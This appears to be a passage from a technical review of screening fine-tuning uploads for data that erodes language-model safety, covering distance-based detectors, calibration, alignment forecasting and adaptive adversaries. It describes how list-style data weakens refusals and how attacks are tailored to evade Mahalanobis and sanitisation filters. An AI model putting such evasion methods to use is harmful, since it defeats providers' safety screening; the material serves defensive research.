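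We don't yet know whether activations or outside embeddings are better at finding safety-eroding text. Chen and colleagues got better results with activations than Ganguly and colleagues did with outside embeddings, but their set-ups differed in other ways too, and neither group trained a model on the text they scored. The speech experiment by Roh and colleagues comes closest to a direct comparison, and for one model the transcripts worked better than its own audio encoder. To settle this for text, a researcher could score the same Alpaca and Dolly examples in both spaces against the same reference set, then train a model on slices of each ranking.

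### Distance from the safety training data

A provider that trains its own models could use its safety training data as the reference set. *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (Hsiung, Pang and colleagues, 2026) investigated whether similarity between this data and the fine-tuning data affects how long safety behaviour lasts.

The researchers started with base models, which have had no safety training, and taught them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. The refusal examples came from a pool of 7,774 harmful requests paired with Llama-2-7B-Chat's responses. For each later fine-tuning dataset, they picked three sets of safety examples: the 1,000 or 5,000 most similar to it, the same number of least similar ones, and a random selection. They measured similarity as the average cosine similarity between last-token activations from a chat model without safety training.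 They then fine-tuned each model on one of four datasets: 100 list-style Alpaca examples, 100 openly harmful examples, all of Alpaca, or the SAMSum dialogue summaries.

Models trained on the most similar safety data were more harmful than those trained on the least similar in 35 of 36 comparisons. In the headline result, a Llama-2-13B model answered 80.33% of harmful requests after training on SAMSum if it had the most similar safety data and 70.00% if it had the least similar, a difference of 10.33 percentage points. Some other differences were larger, up to 20 points for a small Gemma model.

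Many of the models already differed before the later fine-tuning. The next table shows, in percentage points, how much more harmful the models with the most similar safety data were than those with the least similar. The last column averages the four fine-tuning datasets.

| Model | Safety examples | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 5,000 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1,000 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
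| Llama-2-13B | 5,000 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| Llama-2-13B | 1,000 | 5.3 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5,000 | 9.0 | 6.8 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,000 | 2.0 | 13.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5,000 | 5.3 | 6.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,000 | 7.0 | 2.8 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 5,000 | −0.8 | 3.9 |

About six of the ten points in the headline result were therefore probably there from the start. The fairest comparisons are the four in which the models began within two points of each other. The difference afterwards was two to four points in three of these and 13 in the fourth. Hsiung and colleagues give no measure of spread, and the smaller differences could be noise in any single run. But the direction is so consistent that the effect is probably real, though usually modest.

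The finding counts against Guan and colleagues' argument that data outside the scope of safety training are risky. If that were right, fine-tuning data far from the safety examples should do the most damage, but here such data did slightly less. Hsiung and colleagues propose that data similar to the safety examples activate the same internal pathways, so training on them overwrites the parameters responsible for refusals. This explanation fits the first-order theory.

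The reference set in this experiment consisted of refusals to harmful requests, so the result does not count against measuring distance from ordinary data. A fine-tuning example can be far from ordinary instructions and also close to harmful requests. Any claim that distant data are risky therefore has to specify what the data are distant from.

The experiment also varied the safety data and kept the fine-tuning data fixed, whereas a provider has fixed safety data and receives different uploads. Testing whether similarity correctly ranks different uploads for one model would be more direct. Hsiung and colleagues chose Alpaca and SAMSum to represent benign tasks with high and low similarity to the safety data, presumably in that order. With all 7,774 safety examples, fine-tuning on Alpaca left three of the five models more harmful than fine-tuning on SAMSum did, and the other two less harmful.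 The datasets also differ in size, with Alpaca about three times as large. On this evidence, similarity to safety data is not a dependable way to rank uploads.

Hsiung and colleagues recommend using similarity to choose which model to fine-tune. A provider with several safety-trained models could compare a customer's uploaded data with the safety data used to train each one, then fine-tune the model whose safety data are least similar. The comparison takes five to ten minutes on a single graphics processor. Choosing a model this way assumes that the models are otherwise interchangeable, which they may not be for the customer.

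### The model's own answer as the reference

A detector can compare each training example with the answer the model would have given to the same request, instead of comparing all examples with one reference set. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes a score of this kind, tested on Qwen 2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The method starts with a description of a trait, such as evil, sycophancy (insincere flattery) or a tendency to make things up. An automated procedure writes prompts that bring out the trait and prompts that bring out its opposite. The average activations for answers that show the trait, minus the average for answers that do not, give a direction v, called a persona vector. The projection difference of a dataset is then the average over its examples of

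(h_training − h_own) · v

where h_training represents the answer in the dataset and h_own the model's own answer. DataShield later used the same construction with a direction for compliance.

Subtracting the projection of the model's own answer removes much of the request's contribution. Suppose training answer A projects to 4 along the sycophancy direction and answer B projects to 2, so A looks worse. If the model's own answers to the same requests project to 3.9 and −1, the differences are 0.1 for A and 3 for B. Training on A would hardly change the model's sycophancy, while training on B would make it more sycophantic. The subtraction should also reduce false alarms about unusual but harmless uploads. The MOOD detector flagged nearly all Swahili conversations, but a model would normally answer a Swahili request in Swahili, so most of the effect of the language should cancel.

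Anthropic reports that changes in a trait after fine-tuning correlated strongly with how far training moved the model's activations along the persona vector. That movement can only be measured after training, but the projection difference is available beforehand and also predicted well which datasets would produce which traits. The researchers built these datasets to produce bad traits, so they probably differed more from one another than typical uploads do.

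A harder test used LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of a million real conversations with chatbots. Anthropic trained models on the examples with the highest projection differences, on those with the lowest, and on random examples. The high-scoring examples produced more of the trait than random ones, and the low-scoring examples usually produced less. The pattern remained after a language model removed answers that openly showed the trait. Some high-scoring examples were not obviously bad, such as answers to vague requests, which made models more likely to invent facts.

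This is good evidence for using the model's own answers as the reference, particularly because the test included low-scoring examples. It is weaker evidence for using distance, because the projection difference has a sign and measures movement in one chosen direction, so someone must know which trait to look for. The experiments also measured traits, and a model can become more sycophantic without answering more harmful requests. The main drawback is that the model must answer every request in the upload, unless the provider uses a shortcut such as DataShield's.

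### Distance between a request and its answer

Pandey, Simko and colleagues (2025) used a simpler distance in *Accidental Vulnerability*, between the embedding of each request and the embedding of its answer. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on six datasets: Alpaca, one each on electrical engineering, law and cybersecurity, and two that were openly harmful. They then attacked each model with three methods that search for prompts likely to make it comply, and looked for features of the datasets that were associated with a higher attack success rate.

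The embedding distances had almost no correlation with attack success (rank correlations of 0.04 for cosine similarity and −0.04 for Euclidean distance). This is because the two harmful datasets fell in the middle of the similarity range. On average, Alpaca's requests and answers were the least similar, at 0.53, and the legal and engineering ones were the most similar, at about 0.8. Attack success was higher with longer answers and more toxic text (correlations of about 0.7), and lower with a more varied vocabulary in the answers (−0.71).

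Six datasets are too few to establish these correlations. The published p-value for the correlation with answer length is below 0.001, but it matches a sample of 18, which appears to count each dataset once for each attack. With six independent datasets, the same correlation would have a p-value above 0.1. The two harmful datasets also account for nearly all the variation in attack success, so the correlations mostly describe how those two differ from the other four. The harmful datasets raised the average attack success rate from 18.8% to 42.5% and 61.7%, while none of the others raised it above 21.7%.

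The result is weak evidence against using distance from a reference set, because Pandey and colleagues did not measure such distances. But it suggests that any study of distance should also report answer length and toxicity, since a distance score could work only because it correlates with them.

### When Alpaca and Dolly count as normal

T3's reference set includes Alpaca and Dolly, the very datasets in which He and colleagues found examples that erode refusals.

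Such examples occur in clusters within the datasets. Hsiung and colleagues grouped Alpaca into 20 clusters by the activations of Llama-2-7B-Chat, then trained the model on 100 random examples from a cluster of list-style answers, such as three tips for staying healthy. The model went from answering no harmful requests to answering 56.3% of them. Training on the 100 examples closest to harmful answers, chosen with the method of He and colleagues, gave 40.7%. A cluster from Dolly gave 68.7%, compared with 52.3% for the Dolly examples closest to harmful answers. The Dolly cluster contained requests such as sorting musicians into DJs and singers, although Zhang and colleagues had found classification questions mostly among the low-risk Dolly examples for newer models.

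Hsiung and colleagues conclude that a group of very similar examples is dangerous in itself, because the model fits them too narrowly. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) offers some support from openly harmful data. Malware requests were the most alike of the categories it compares, with an average cosine similarity of 0.795, and models trained on them became especially unsafe. Legal opinions, at 0.636, did less damage. But these categories differ in many other ways, and the Alpaca cluster was chosen for its list format, which was already known to be harmful. Training on several equally tight clusters without lists would separate the effect of similarity from that of the list format. A provider could easily measure the similarity of examples in an upload, but most legitimate fine-tuning data are narrow on purpose, so this measure alone would flag many harmless uploads.

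A large damaging cluster inside the reference set makes similar new examples look normal. Suppose such a cluster makes up a share p of the reference set and lies a distance D from everything else along some direction. It pulls the mean towards itself by pD, so its members deviate from the mean by (1 − p)D. It also raises the variance in that direction to at least p(1 − p)D². Dividing the deviation by the standard deviation gives a Mahalanobis distance along that direction of at most

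√((1 − p)/p)

however large D is. If the cluster is one-twentieth of the reference set, the limit is about 4.4, which adds at most 19 to the squared distance. For Gaussian vectors with 4,096 coordinates, the squared distance of an ordinary example is about 4,096, with a standard deviation of about 90. An extra 19 would be lost in the noise.

Nearest-neighbour distance has the same problem. One-twentieth of Alpaca is about 2,600 examples, so a new list of health tips would have enough close neighbours even with k = 1,000. A refusal of a harmful request would have far fewer. The detector could therefore pass examples that weaken refusals and flag examples that strengthen them. Switching from outside embeddings to activations would not solve this, because the problem comes from the contents of the reference set.

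The simplest precaution is to fine-tune the model on the reference set and then measure its refusals. If they weaken, the set is not a safe standard for normal data for that model. One possible replacement keeps the questions from Alpaca and Dolly but uses answers written by the model, which Fraser and colleagues found much less damaging to train on. Distance from such a set would measure how far an upload departs from the model's existing behaviour. But customers fine-tune a model to change its behaviour, so many useful uploads would also look distant.

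## Calibration of scores and thresholds

Distances have no fixed scale. Feng and colleagues report that Mahalanobis distances in their tests typically fell between 50 and 100, but another model, layer or reference set would give a different range. Before acting on a distance of 90, a provider has to find out how often ordinary examples lie at least that far out, usually by scoring a sample of them and counting those that do.

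### From a distance to a p-value

The simplest rule is a quantile threshold. The provider holds back some ordinary examples that played no part in fitting the mean and covariance, scores them, and picks the distance t that only a chosen share α of ordinary examples exceed:

P(s(z) > t) = α for ordinary z

Feng and colleagues used α = 1%. With 999 held-out examples, t can be the tenth-largest distance, and the detector flags every new example whose distance is greater than t.

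A conformal p-value gives each example a number instead of a yes or no. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, use a formula that, for distances, becomes

p(z) = (1 + number of held-out examples at least as far out as z) / (n + 1)

where n is the number of held-out examples, which together form the calibration set. If four of 999 calibration examples lie at least as far out as z, then p(z) = 5/1,000 = 0.005. Flagging every example with p ≤ 0.01 gives the same result as the threshold above.

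The method assumes that an ordinary new example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every order they could have arrived in is equally likely. Independent draws from a single source satisfy this. An ordinary new example is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when all the distances are ranked, so it has a 10 in 1,000 chance of landing in the top ten. In general, the probability that an ordinary example gets a p-value of t or less is at most t. This holds even if the vectors aren't Gaussian and the score is poor.

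The guarantee holds on average over many possible calibration sets, but a provider has only one. For a single set, the actual false positive rate follows a Beta distribution. With 999 calibration examples and a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate lies between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of cases. Bates and colleagues point out that it can exceed 1.5% even with 1,600 examples. They also derive stricter p-values that are valid for at least 90% of calibration sets but lower recall somewhat. With 1,000 calibration examples, the adjustment raises a p-value of 0.025 to about 0.038 and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to 0.0046.

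### When harmful examples are rare

Suppose an upload has 100,000 examples, of which 100 are harmful, and a detector has a 1% false positive rate and 50% recall. It flags 999 of the 99,900 ordinary examples and 50 of the harmful ones. Its precision, the share of flagged examples that are harmful, is 50/1,049, or about 5%.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the provider responds to flags. Deleting all the flagged examples removes about 1% of the customer's data, which is usually tolerable, although 50 harmful examples remain. A reviewer who reads the flagged examples would check about 21 for each harmful one found. A provider that rejects any upload with a flagged example would turn away almost every large upload, since even 100,000 ordinary examples would produce about 1,000 flags.

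Filters that look for abnormal groups within a dataset have a similar problem. *GradSentry* (2026), a study of filters for examples with hidden triggers, found that some clustering-based methods singled out groups of ordinary examples even in entirely clean data. On the question-answering dataset WebQA, the share of clean examples retained fell to 89.36%, so filtering would remove more than a tenth of the data for no benefit.

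To raise precision to 50% at the same recall, the provider would need a false positive rate of about 0.05%. With 999 calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 0.1%, so the provider cannot set a p-value threshold for that rate.

### Why 999 calibration examples can flag nothing

The Benjamini-Hochberg rule is a standard way to choose a threshold when testing many examples at once. It limits the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of flagged examples that are ordinary, counted as zero when nothing is flagged. The provider chooses a limit q, sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most qr/m, and flags the examples with the r smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the limit holds for conformal p-values, again on average over calibration sets, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration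 set.

Apply the rule to the upload of 100,000 with q = 10% and 999 calibration examples. Assume a perfect score, so that all 100 harmful examples lie further out than any calibration example. Each gets the smallest possible p-value, 0.001. About 100 of the ordinary examples also get it by chance, which makes about 200 in total. But for the rule to accept a p-value of 0.001, we need

0.001 ≤ 0.1 × r / 100,000

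and therefore r ≥ 1,000. Higher p-values don't help, since about 300 examples have a p-value of 0.002 or less and the rule would require 2,000. The detector has ranked every harmful example as high as possible, and the rule flags nothing.

In general, the rule must flag either nothing or at least m/(q(n + 1)) examples, rounded up (Choi, 2026, *Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift*). The provider would need at least 9,999 calibration examples for the rule to be able to flag as few as 100 examples in this upload. Choi also proves a limit on how often the rule can flag anything when there are fewer harmful examples than the minimum it can flag. Here that limit is about 11%, however good the score.

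One proposed remedy is to randomise the p-values, so that an example with the smallest value, 0.001, gets a random number between 0 and 0.001. Deng and Fu (2026), in *Smoothed Conformal Testing with Small Calibration Sets*, find that this can produce flags where the ordinary method cannot, but that it does not generally replace a larger calibration set. This is because in the example, with about 200 examples sharing the lowest p-value, the randomised rule would flag something only about one time in five. When it did, it would choose at random among harmful and ordinary examples, so about half of its flags would be wrong. The false discovery rate would still be about 10%, but only because the rule flags nothing the other four times in five.

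A provider may instead want to test whether the upload as a whole is unusual. Fisher's method combines all the p-values into one test, but it assumes that they are independent. Conformal p-values are dependent because an unrepresentative calibration set shifts all of them together. Bates and colleagues show that when an upload is three times the size of the calibration set, a test meant to raise false alarms 5% of the time does so 20.5% of the time. Their formula gives a rate of about 43% for an upload of 100,000 examples and a calibration set of 999. A provider would need to apply the correction they propose before rejecting whole uploads on this basis.

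### What breaks calibration

Setting the threshold on the same examples used to fit the detector can cause far too many false positives. With nearest-neighbour distance and k = 1, every reference example is its own nearest neighbour at distance zero, so the threshold would be zero and the detector would flag almost everything new. Mahalanobis distance has a milder version of this problem. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,024 coordinates and 10,000 texts, a threshold that only 1% of the fitting examples exceed would flag about 60% of new examples from the same source. In practice, one detector discussed below had an actual false positive rate of 77%.

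New domains and languages break the exchangeability assumption, as when the MOOD detector flagged nearly all harmless Swahili conversations. Even a small mismatch can greatly raise the false discovery rate when the provider uses the Benjamini-Hochberg rule. Choi gives an example with 999 calibration examples and 2,000 new ones, 80% of them ordinary, and q = 10%. The rule can then flag as few as 20 examples. Suppose 1.5% of the ordinary examples come from an unfamiliar source and lie further out than any calibration example. On average there will be about 24 of these, and the chance of at least 20 is 82%. If all the harmful examples have small distances, every flagged example is ordinary, so the false discovery rate is at least 82% instead of 10%. This is a deliberately bad case, but two dozen harmless conversations in a new language could produce it. A larger calibration set can make the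 problem worse, because fewer outlying examples are then enough to trigger the rule.

Reweighting the calibration examples to resemble the upload can help if the provider knows how the two differ. *Almost Controlled* (2026) shows that, after reweighting, the Benjamini-Hochberg rule can slightly exceed its limit on the false discovery rate. In one constructed case with a 10% limit, the rate is about 0.1 + 0.188/√n with n calibration examples, or 10.6% when n is 1,000. This excess is small compared with the error from ignoring the mismatch.

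Choi's alternative is to label a random sample of the new data and calibrate on the examples labelled ordinary. This avoids the mismatch, but the sample has to be large enough for the rule to flag anything. The labeller must also recognise ordinary examples, which is difficult when the examples to exclude look benign.

Text length can distort both a threshold and the evaluation of a score. Suppose a threshold meant to flag 1% of ordinary answers flags 1.9% of short ones and 0.1% of long ones. If the calibration set has equal numbers of each, the overall rate is 1% as intended, but a customer who uploads only short answers will see nearly twice that. Separate thresholds for different lengths would fix this, but each needs its own calibration examples.

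Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, checked how much of several detectors' success came from text length. One score, based on how a small model's activations spread and drift across its layers, detected spam with an AUROC of 0.919, but the AUROC fell to 0.530 when Saghir compared only texts of similar length. Under the same control, another score, a distance computed from changes between layers, rose from 0.828 to 0.848 on the same task, so length doesn't explain every good result.

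### Unusualness and risk

A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of ordinary examples lie at least as far out as the one being scored, not that the example has a 99.5% chance of being harmful. A detector calibrated on Alpaca would pass about 99% of similar examples, even though training on Alpaca can erode refusals.

Correct calibration doesn't ensure that harmful examples have small p-values. Saghir used nine features of a model's activations to separate hateful posts from ordinary posts of similar length. A classifier trained on labelled examples had an AUROC of 0.644, so the features contained some useful information. Distance from the ordinary posts had an AUROC of only 0.444, which means that hateful posts tended to score as slightly less unusual than ordinary ones.

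This happened because the hateful posts formed a tighter cluster, although its centre was further from the reference mean. A group's mean squared distance from the reference mean is the squared distance of its centre plus its variance. In one dimension, suppose the reference mean is 0, ordinary posts have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and hateful posts have a mean of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25. The mean squared distances are then 1 and 0.5, so the hateful posts lie closer on average. If both groups follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary posts would flag only about one in 60,000 hateful ones.

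Turning a distance into a risk requires comparing it with the outcome of interest. Ievtushenko, Lämmel and Jürjens (2026), in *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances*, did this for models that look for security flaws in code. Accuracy fell most on code from unfamiliar projects, even though code from a later period lay furthest from the training data. Closeness to known vulnerable code was more informative. The rate of false alarms on repaired code, which a developer can read directly as a risk, rose from 9.4% in the tenth of cases with the lowest risk scores to 58.8% in the tenth with the highest.

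For safety erosion, every new label requires a fine-tuning run and an evaluation, which makes calibrated risk far more expensive than calibrated unusualness.

### Alignment Forecasting

In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) collected such labels from more than 180 combinations of model and dataset. Their benchmark has over 5,000 questions, covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of failure, such as deception, sycophancy and harmful compliance. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would meaningfully increase a given failure.

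Ten of the datasets have a narrow flaw, such as finance answers that state uncertain predictions confidently. The researchers kept only flawed answers that a GPT-5 monitor did not flag as unsafe. Six datasets contain harmless questions and answers. The other 16 come from two real training collections, some with flawed examples mixed in at 10% to 50%.

Chen, Lee and colleagues labelled each case by giving the model 200 multiple-choice questions, each with one misaligned answer, before and after fine-tuning, with 20 attempts at each question. They counted the failure as having emerged if the model chose the misaligned answer statistically significantly more often after fine-tuning and the rise was larger than harmless training would normally cause. They estimated the normal rise by fine-tuning each model on the six harmless datasets.

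Their forecaster combines four numbers in a logistic regression, a standard formula for turning inputs into a probability. The first two are how often the failure emerged in earlier training runs and how often the model chose the misaligned answer before fine-tuning. To produce the other two, a GPT-5 agent searches the dataset and writes a short report, and Gemini 2.5 Pro then scores from 0 to 100 how coherently the data push a model towards a given failure. The third number is the score for the failure in question, and the fourth is the highest score across all 16 failures, which serves as a measure of how broadly the data encourage misbehaviour. When all four inputs are at their average values, the formula gives a probability of about 12%. Raising both dataset scores by one standard deviation increases this to about 48%.

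Chen, Lee and colleagues fitted the formula on weaker models and tested it on the five strongest, using datasets they had not used for fitting. The failure emerged in 95 of the 426 test cases, or 22%. The table compares forecasts by AUROC and Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the failure emerged and 0 if not). Lower Brier scores are better.

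| Forecast | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| Always 22% | 0.500 | 0.173 |
| Open model fine-tuned to forecast | 0.682 | 0.165 |
| Regression without the two dataset scores | 0.736 | 0.148 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers | 0.785 | 0.206 |
| Regression with all four numbers | 0.801 | 0.134 |

The full regression's Brier score is about 23% lower than that of a constant 22% forecast, a moderate improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the cases almost as well using the same four numbers, but its probabilities were less accurate than always answering 22%. A provider could use either the regression or GPT-5.6 Sol to choose the riskiest uploads for testing, but needs the regression to weigh an upload's risk against the downsides of rejecting it. The regression's probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by about five percentage points on average.

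The 426 cases are not fully independent, because they come from only 27 fine-tuned models and nine datasets. Each model accounts for up to 16 cases, one per failure. Across 200 random splits of the models and datasets, the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90. Three of the forecaster's four inputs are the same whichever model someone plans to train, so it mainly estimates how hazardous a dataset is.

Harmful compliance is only one of the 16 failures, so these figures don't show how well the method predicts weakened refusals. None of the inputs is a distance. If adding an OOD score as a fifth input lowered the Brier score on new datasets, that would show that unusualness helps predict risk beyond what a model can learn by reading the data.

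### Filtering UltraChat

Chen, Lee and colleagues also used the forecasts to filter 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a general training dataset, that had already passed OpenAI's moderation filter. In each round, the forecaster predicted which failures the data might cause, and a classifier deleted conversations that displayed those failures. The rounds stopped when no predicted risk exceeded its level for harmless data, which left 756 conversations.

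The next table shows how much fine-tuning increased the share of misaligned multiple-choice answers, in percentage points averaged over 15 failures. The last column is a control with the same number of conversations deleted at random.

| Model | No filter | Forecast-based filter | Random removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
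| Qwen3.6-27B | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 | at most 0.02 |

The filter worked better than removing conversations at random on two models and worse on GPT-4.1. All the effects are small, and random removal oddly doubled the rise for the smallest model, which suggests considerable noise. The filter did better when there was more to remove. After the researchers replaced a tenth of the data with sycophantic business advice, the filter reduced the rise by 26% for Qwen3.5-4B and 59% for Nemotron-3 Super, compared with no filtering.

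It is unclear whether filtering helps in open-ended conversation. Chen, Lee and colleagues tested versions of GPT-4.1 with Petri, a tool in which one model holds long conversations with another and a judge rates the behaviour from 1 (not concerning) to 10. The original model averaged 2.82, the one trained on all the UltraChat data 2.95, and the one trained on the filtered data 2.91. The difference of 0.04 between the two trained versions was indistinguishable from zero. The filtered version also showed no advantage when the researchers limited conversations to ten turns instead of 30. They suggest that forecasts for whole datasets may be too imprecise for choosing individual examples to delete, and that multiple-choice answers may be a poor guide to behaviour in conversation.

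## Adversaries who adapt to the detector

Tests of distance-based detectors mostly use data that nobody wrote to evade them. A provider that screens uploads may also face an adaptive adversary, someone who knows that a detector is in use and shapes data to pass it. A detector that catches 95% of a fixed collection of harmful examples still passes one in twenty. Because an adversary can choose what to submit, the average over the collection is a poor guide to what the detector would catch in practice.

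In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) tested five filters that remove unusual examples from a classifier's training data, including filters based on distance from the class mean and distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour. None of the existing attacks they tried got past the filters, so testing only those attacks would have suggested that the filters worked. Attacks designed to evade the filters did get past them. With only 3% added data, these attacks raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to 24% and a film-review classifier's error from 12% to 29%.

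In their study of locally sparse activations, Chen and colleagues found a similar gap for prompts to a chat model. Their simpler local method averaged an AUROC of 0.937 on fixed test sets with Llama-3-8B. In an adaptive attack using 50 harmful requests, the model complied with 49 and the detector flagged none. The attack was tailored to the model but not the detector, so one tailored to both should be at least as strong. A detector with a high AUROC on fixed data offers little protection here, because an adversary only needs individual prompts to score below one threshold. Chen and colleagues therefore claim only that their method detects new kinds of unsafe input from people who are not trying to evade it.

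### What a fair test has to state

A result against an adaptive adversary is hard to interpret unless the researchers state what the adversary knew. The adversary may know only that the provider measures distance, or may also know the embedding model, the reference set and the threshold. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) assume that the adversary knows all the clean training data and the defender's whole procedure.

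Researchers also need to state the adversary's budget, including the share of the data they control and the number of uploads they can try. Classifier studies often assume a small share, such as 3%, because many people contribute to the data, but a fine-tuning customer supplies the whole upload. For Hu and colleagues' gradient filter, GradShield, the share mattered even when the harmful data had not been adapted to the filter. After one round of filtering, the attack success rate was 1% when 10% of the data was harmful, 45% at 70%, and 95% at 90%.

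The test must then measure the damage from training on the data that passes the filter, at a stated false positive rate, which conformal p-values can control. The detection rate alone can mislead. In an experiment by Pan and colleagues, two filters caught the same share of planted examples but left very different attack success rates. A filter that catches none of an adversary's examples could still be useful if the only examples that can pass it do little damage.

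### A limit on what an adversary can achieve

Steinhardt and colleagues calculated how much damage an adversary can do with examples that pass a filter. They studied classifiers that sort inputs x into two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1. The defender has n clean training examples, and the adversary adds εn more, so ε = 0.03 means three added examples for every hundred clean ones. The defender deletes every example outside an accepted region F, for instance every example further than r from its class mean, and trains on the rest.

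The argument starts from the model's loss on new data. If the dataset is large and the model does not overfit, this is close to its average loss on the clean training data. Losses are never negative, so including the adversary's examples can only increase the total:

test loss ≈ (1/n) L(θ; clean) ≤ (1/n) L(θ; clean + added)

Here θ is the model's parameters and L is the sum of the losses. Training chooses the θ that makes the right-hand side as small as possible. The result is therefore no worse than any other fixed θ would give on the same data. For a fixed θ, the adversary can do no better than to give every added example the highest loss that the filter accepts. This gives the bound

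worst-case loss ≤ (1/n) L(θ; clean) + ε · max ℓ(θ; x, y) over all (x, y) in F

where ℓ is the loss on one example. The bound holds for every θ, so the defender can search for the θ that makes it lowest. It also assumes that the filter does not delete clean examples that matter much for training.

The filter's effect is all in the last term. Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y θ·x), which is zero for examples the model classifies correctly by a wide enough margin. With a distance filter of radius r, the highest loss the filter accepts in class y is

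max(0, 1 − y θ·μ + r‖θ‖)

where μ is the class mean. Suppose y θ·μ is 3 for both classes, ‖θ‖ is 1 and the average clean loss is 0.02. With r = 1.5, no accepted example has any loss, so the bound stays at 0.02 however many the adversary adds. With r = 6, the highest accepted loss is 4, and 3% added data raises the bound to 0.02 + 0.03 × 4 = 0.14. Every misclassified example has a hinge loss of at least 1, so the error rate can be at most 14%.

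The next table gives the highest error rates that Steinhardt and colleagues' attacks achieved. Their filter combined distance from the class mean with distance along the line between the two class means. In one version the defender knew the true class means, and in the other they estimated them from the mixture of clean and added data.

| Data | Added data, relative to clean | Error before | True means | Estimated means |
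|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 1s and 7s | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 40% |
| Photographs of dogs and fish | 30% | 1% | at most 4% | 22% |
| Film reviews | 3% | 12% | 23% | not reported |

With the true means, the bound guaranteed an error of at most 7% for the digits and 10% for the photographs, whatever the adversary did. This guarantee is much stronger evidence than a list of failed attacks. But the thresholds in the illustrations reject 30% of clean examples, which few fine-tuning customers would accept.

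Estimating the means from the mixed data made the filter much weaker when the adversary added a lot of data, although both image datasets remained safe with up to 5% added. Filters such as SAFT, which computes its mean and main direction from the upload itself, may have the same weakness. A provider can avoid the problem by using a fixed reference set that customers cannot alter.

For text, the bound was far above the damage that the best attack achieved, and the true worst case lies somewhere between them. The gap arose partly because the calculation allowed fractional word counts, which no real text has, and partly because the search for the worst attack was only approximate. The film reviews were also easier to attack in practice. They contain 89,527 different words, most of them irrelevant to whether a review is favourable, so an adversary has many ways to alter the data within any given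 distance.

### Why the bound does not cover language models

The derivation assumes that training finds the best possible parameters. This is realistic for these classifiers because their loss is convex, so training cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Language models have non-convex losses, and Steinhardt and colleagues say that their upper bounds are not valid for such losses.

The bound also limits the loss on the clean data, which may have nothing to do with safety. If a customer's clean examples are mathematics problems, a model can have a low loss on them even if it has stopped refusing harmful requests altogether. A provider could add refusals to the training data so the loss covered them, but the loss would still be non-convex.

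For a linear classifier, the filter measures distance on the same vector x that determines the loss, so limiting the distance limits the loss. Limiting the distance between conversations does not guarantee a similar limit on the effects of training on them. The accepted region may also contain damaging examples from the start, as when Alpaca is the reference set. If the customer controls the entire upload, there may be no clean data to dilute the damage.

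### From 100% detection to none

*A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (Borji, 2026) tested Mahalanobis distance directly against an adaptive adversary, though with images. The pictures were altered so heavily that people could hardly recognise them, but the classifier still gave the original label with near-total confidence. In a pilot with five people, recognition fell to about 8% for the most heavily altered pictures.

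At a false positive rate of about 5%, Mahalanobis distance flagged every altered picture. It did less well on foreign images, flagging 70% of a set of house-number photographs. When the adversary took the detector into account, the detector flagged none of the altered pictures. They were altered just as heavily as before, and the classifier still kept the original label at least 99% of the time. The table gives the share of pictures each of four detectors flagged.

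| Pictures | Mahalanobis, shared covariance | Mahalanobis, one covariance per class | Mahalanobis, earlier layer | Nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (false positives) | 4% | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Altered, not adapted | 100% | 95% | 100% | 0% |
| Adapted to the first detector | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Adapted to detectors on both layers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

With a threshold set on held-out images, the detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class caught none of the adversary's adapted pictures. An earlier threshold, set on the same images used to fit the detector, had flagged all of the adapted pictures, but it also flagged 77% of new ordinary images. Each class has only a tenth of the images used for fitting, which probably made the separate matrices fit chance features of those images more closely.

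The result may not transfer fully to fine-tuning data. Words, unlike pixel values, cannot be changed by tiny amounts, and an adversary who supplies training data must also make sure that training on it has the intended effect. An, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* that altered fine-tuning data can pass content filters much more often than the original harmful examples.

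### Secrecy and multiple detectors

Steinhardt and colleagues reject secrecy about the detector as a main defence because a determined adversary can often work out how a system operates. In Borji's experiment, the adapted pictures also passed a second Mahalanobis detector fitted to different images, so the adversary needed to know only the type of detector. Secrecy can still make an attack harder, which is a modest reason to measure distance in activations that customers cannot compute.

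Using several detectors makes the accepted region smaller, and in the analysis by Steinhardt and colleagues, a smaller region can only lower the bound. In practice, the gain depends on whether the adversary has overlooked one of the detectors. Borji's earlier-layer detector still caught 22% of pictures adapted to the last layer, but none of those adapted to both layers. Koh and colleagues designed attacks that could get past a range of filters at once. More detectors also produce more false alarms. Five independent detectors that each flag 1% of ordinary examples would together flag 4.9%.

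### Testing the upload as a whole

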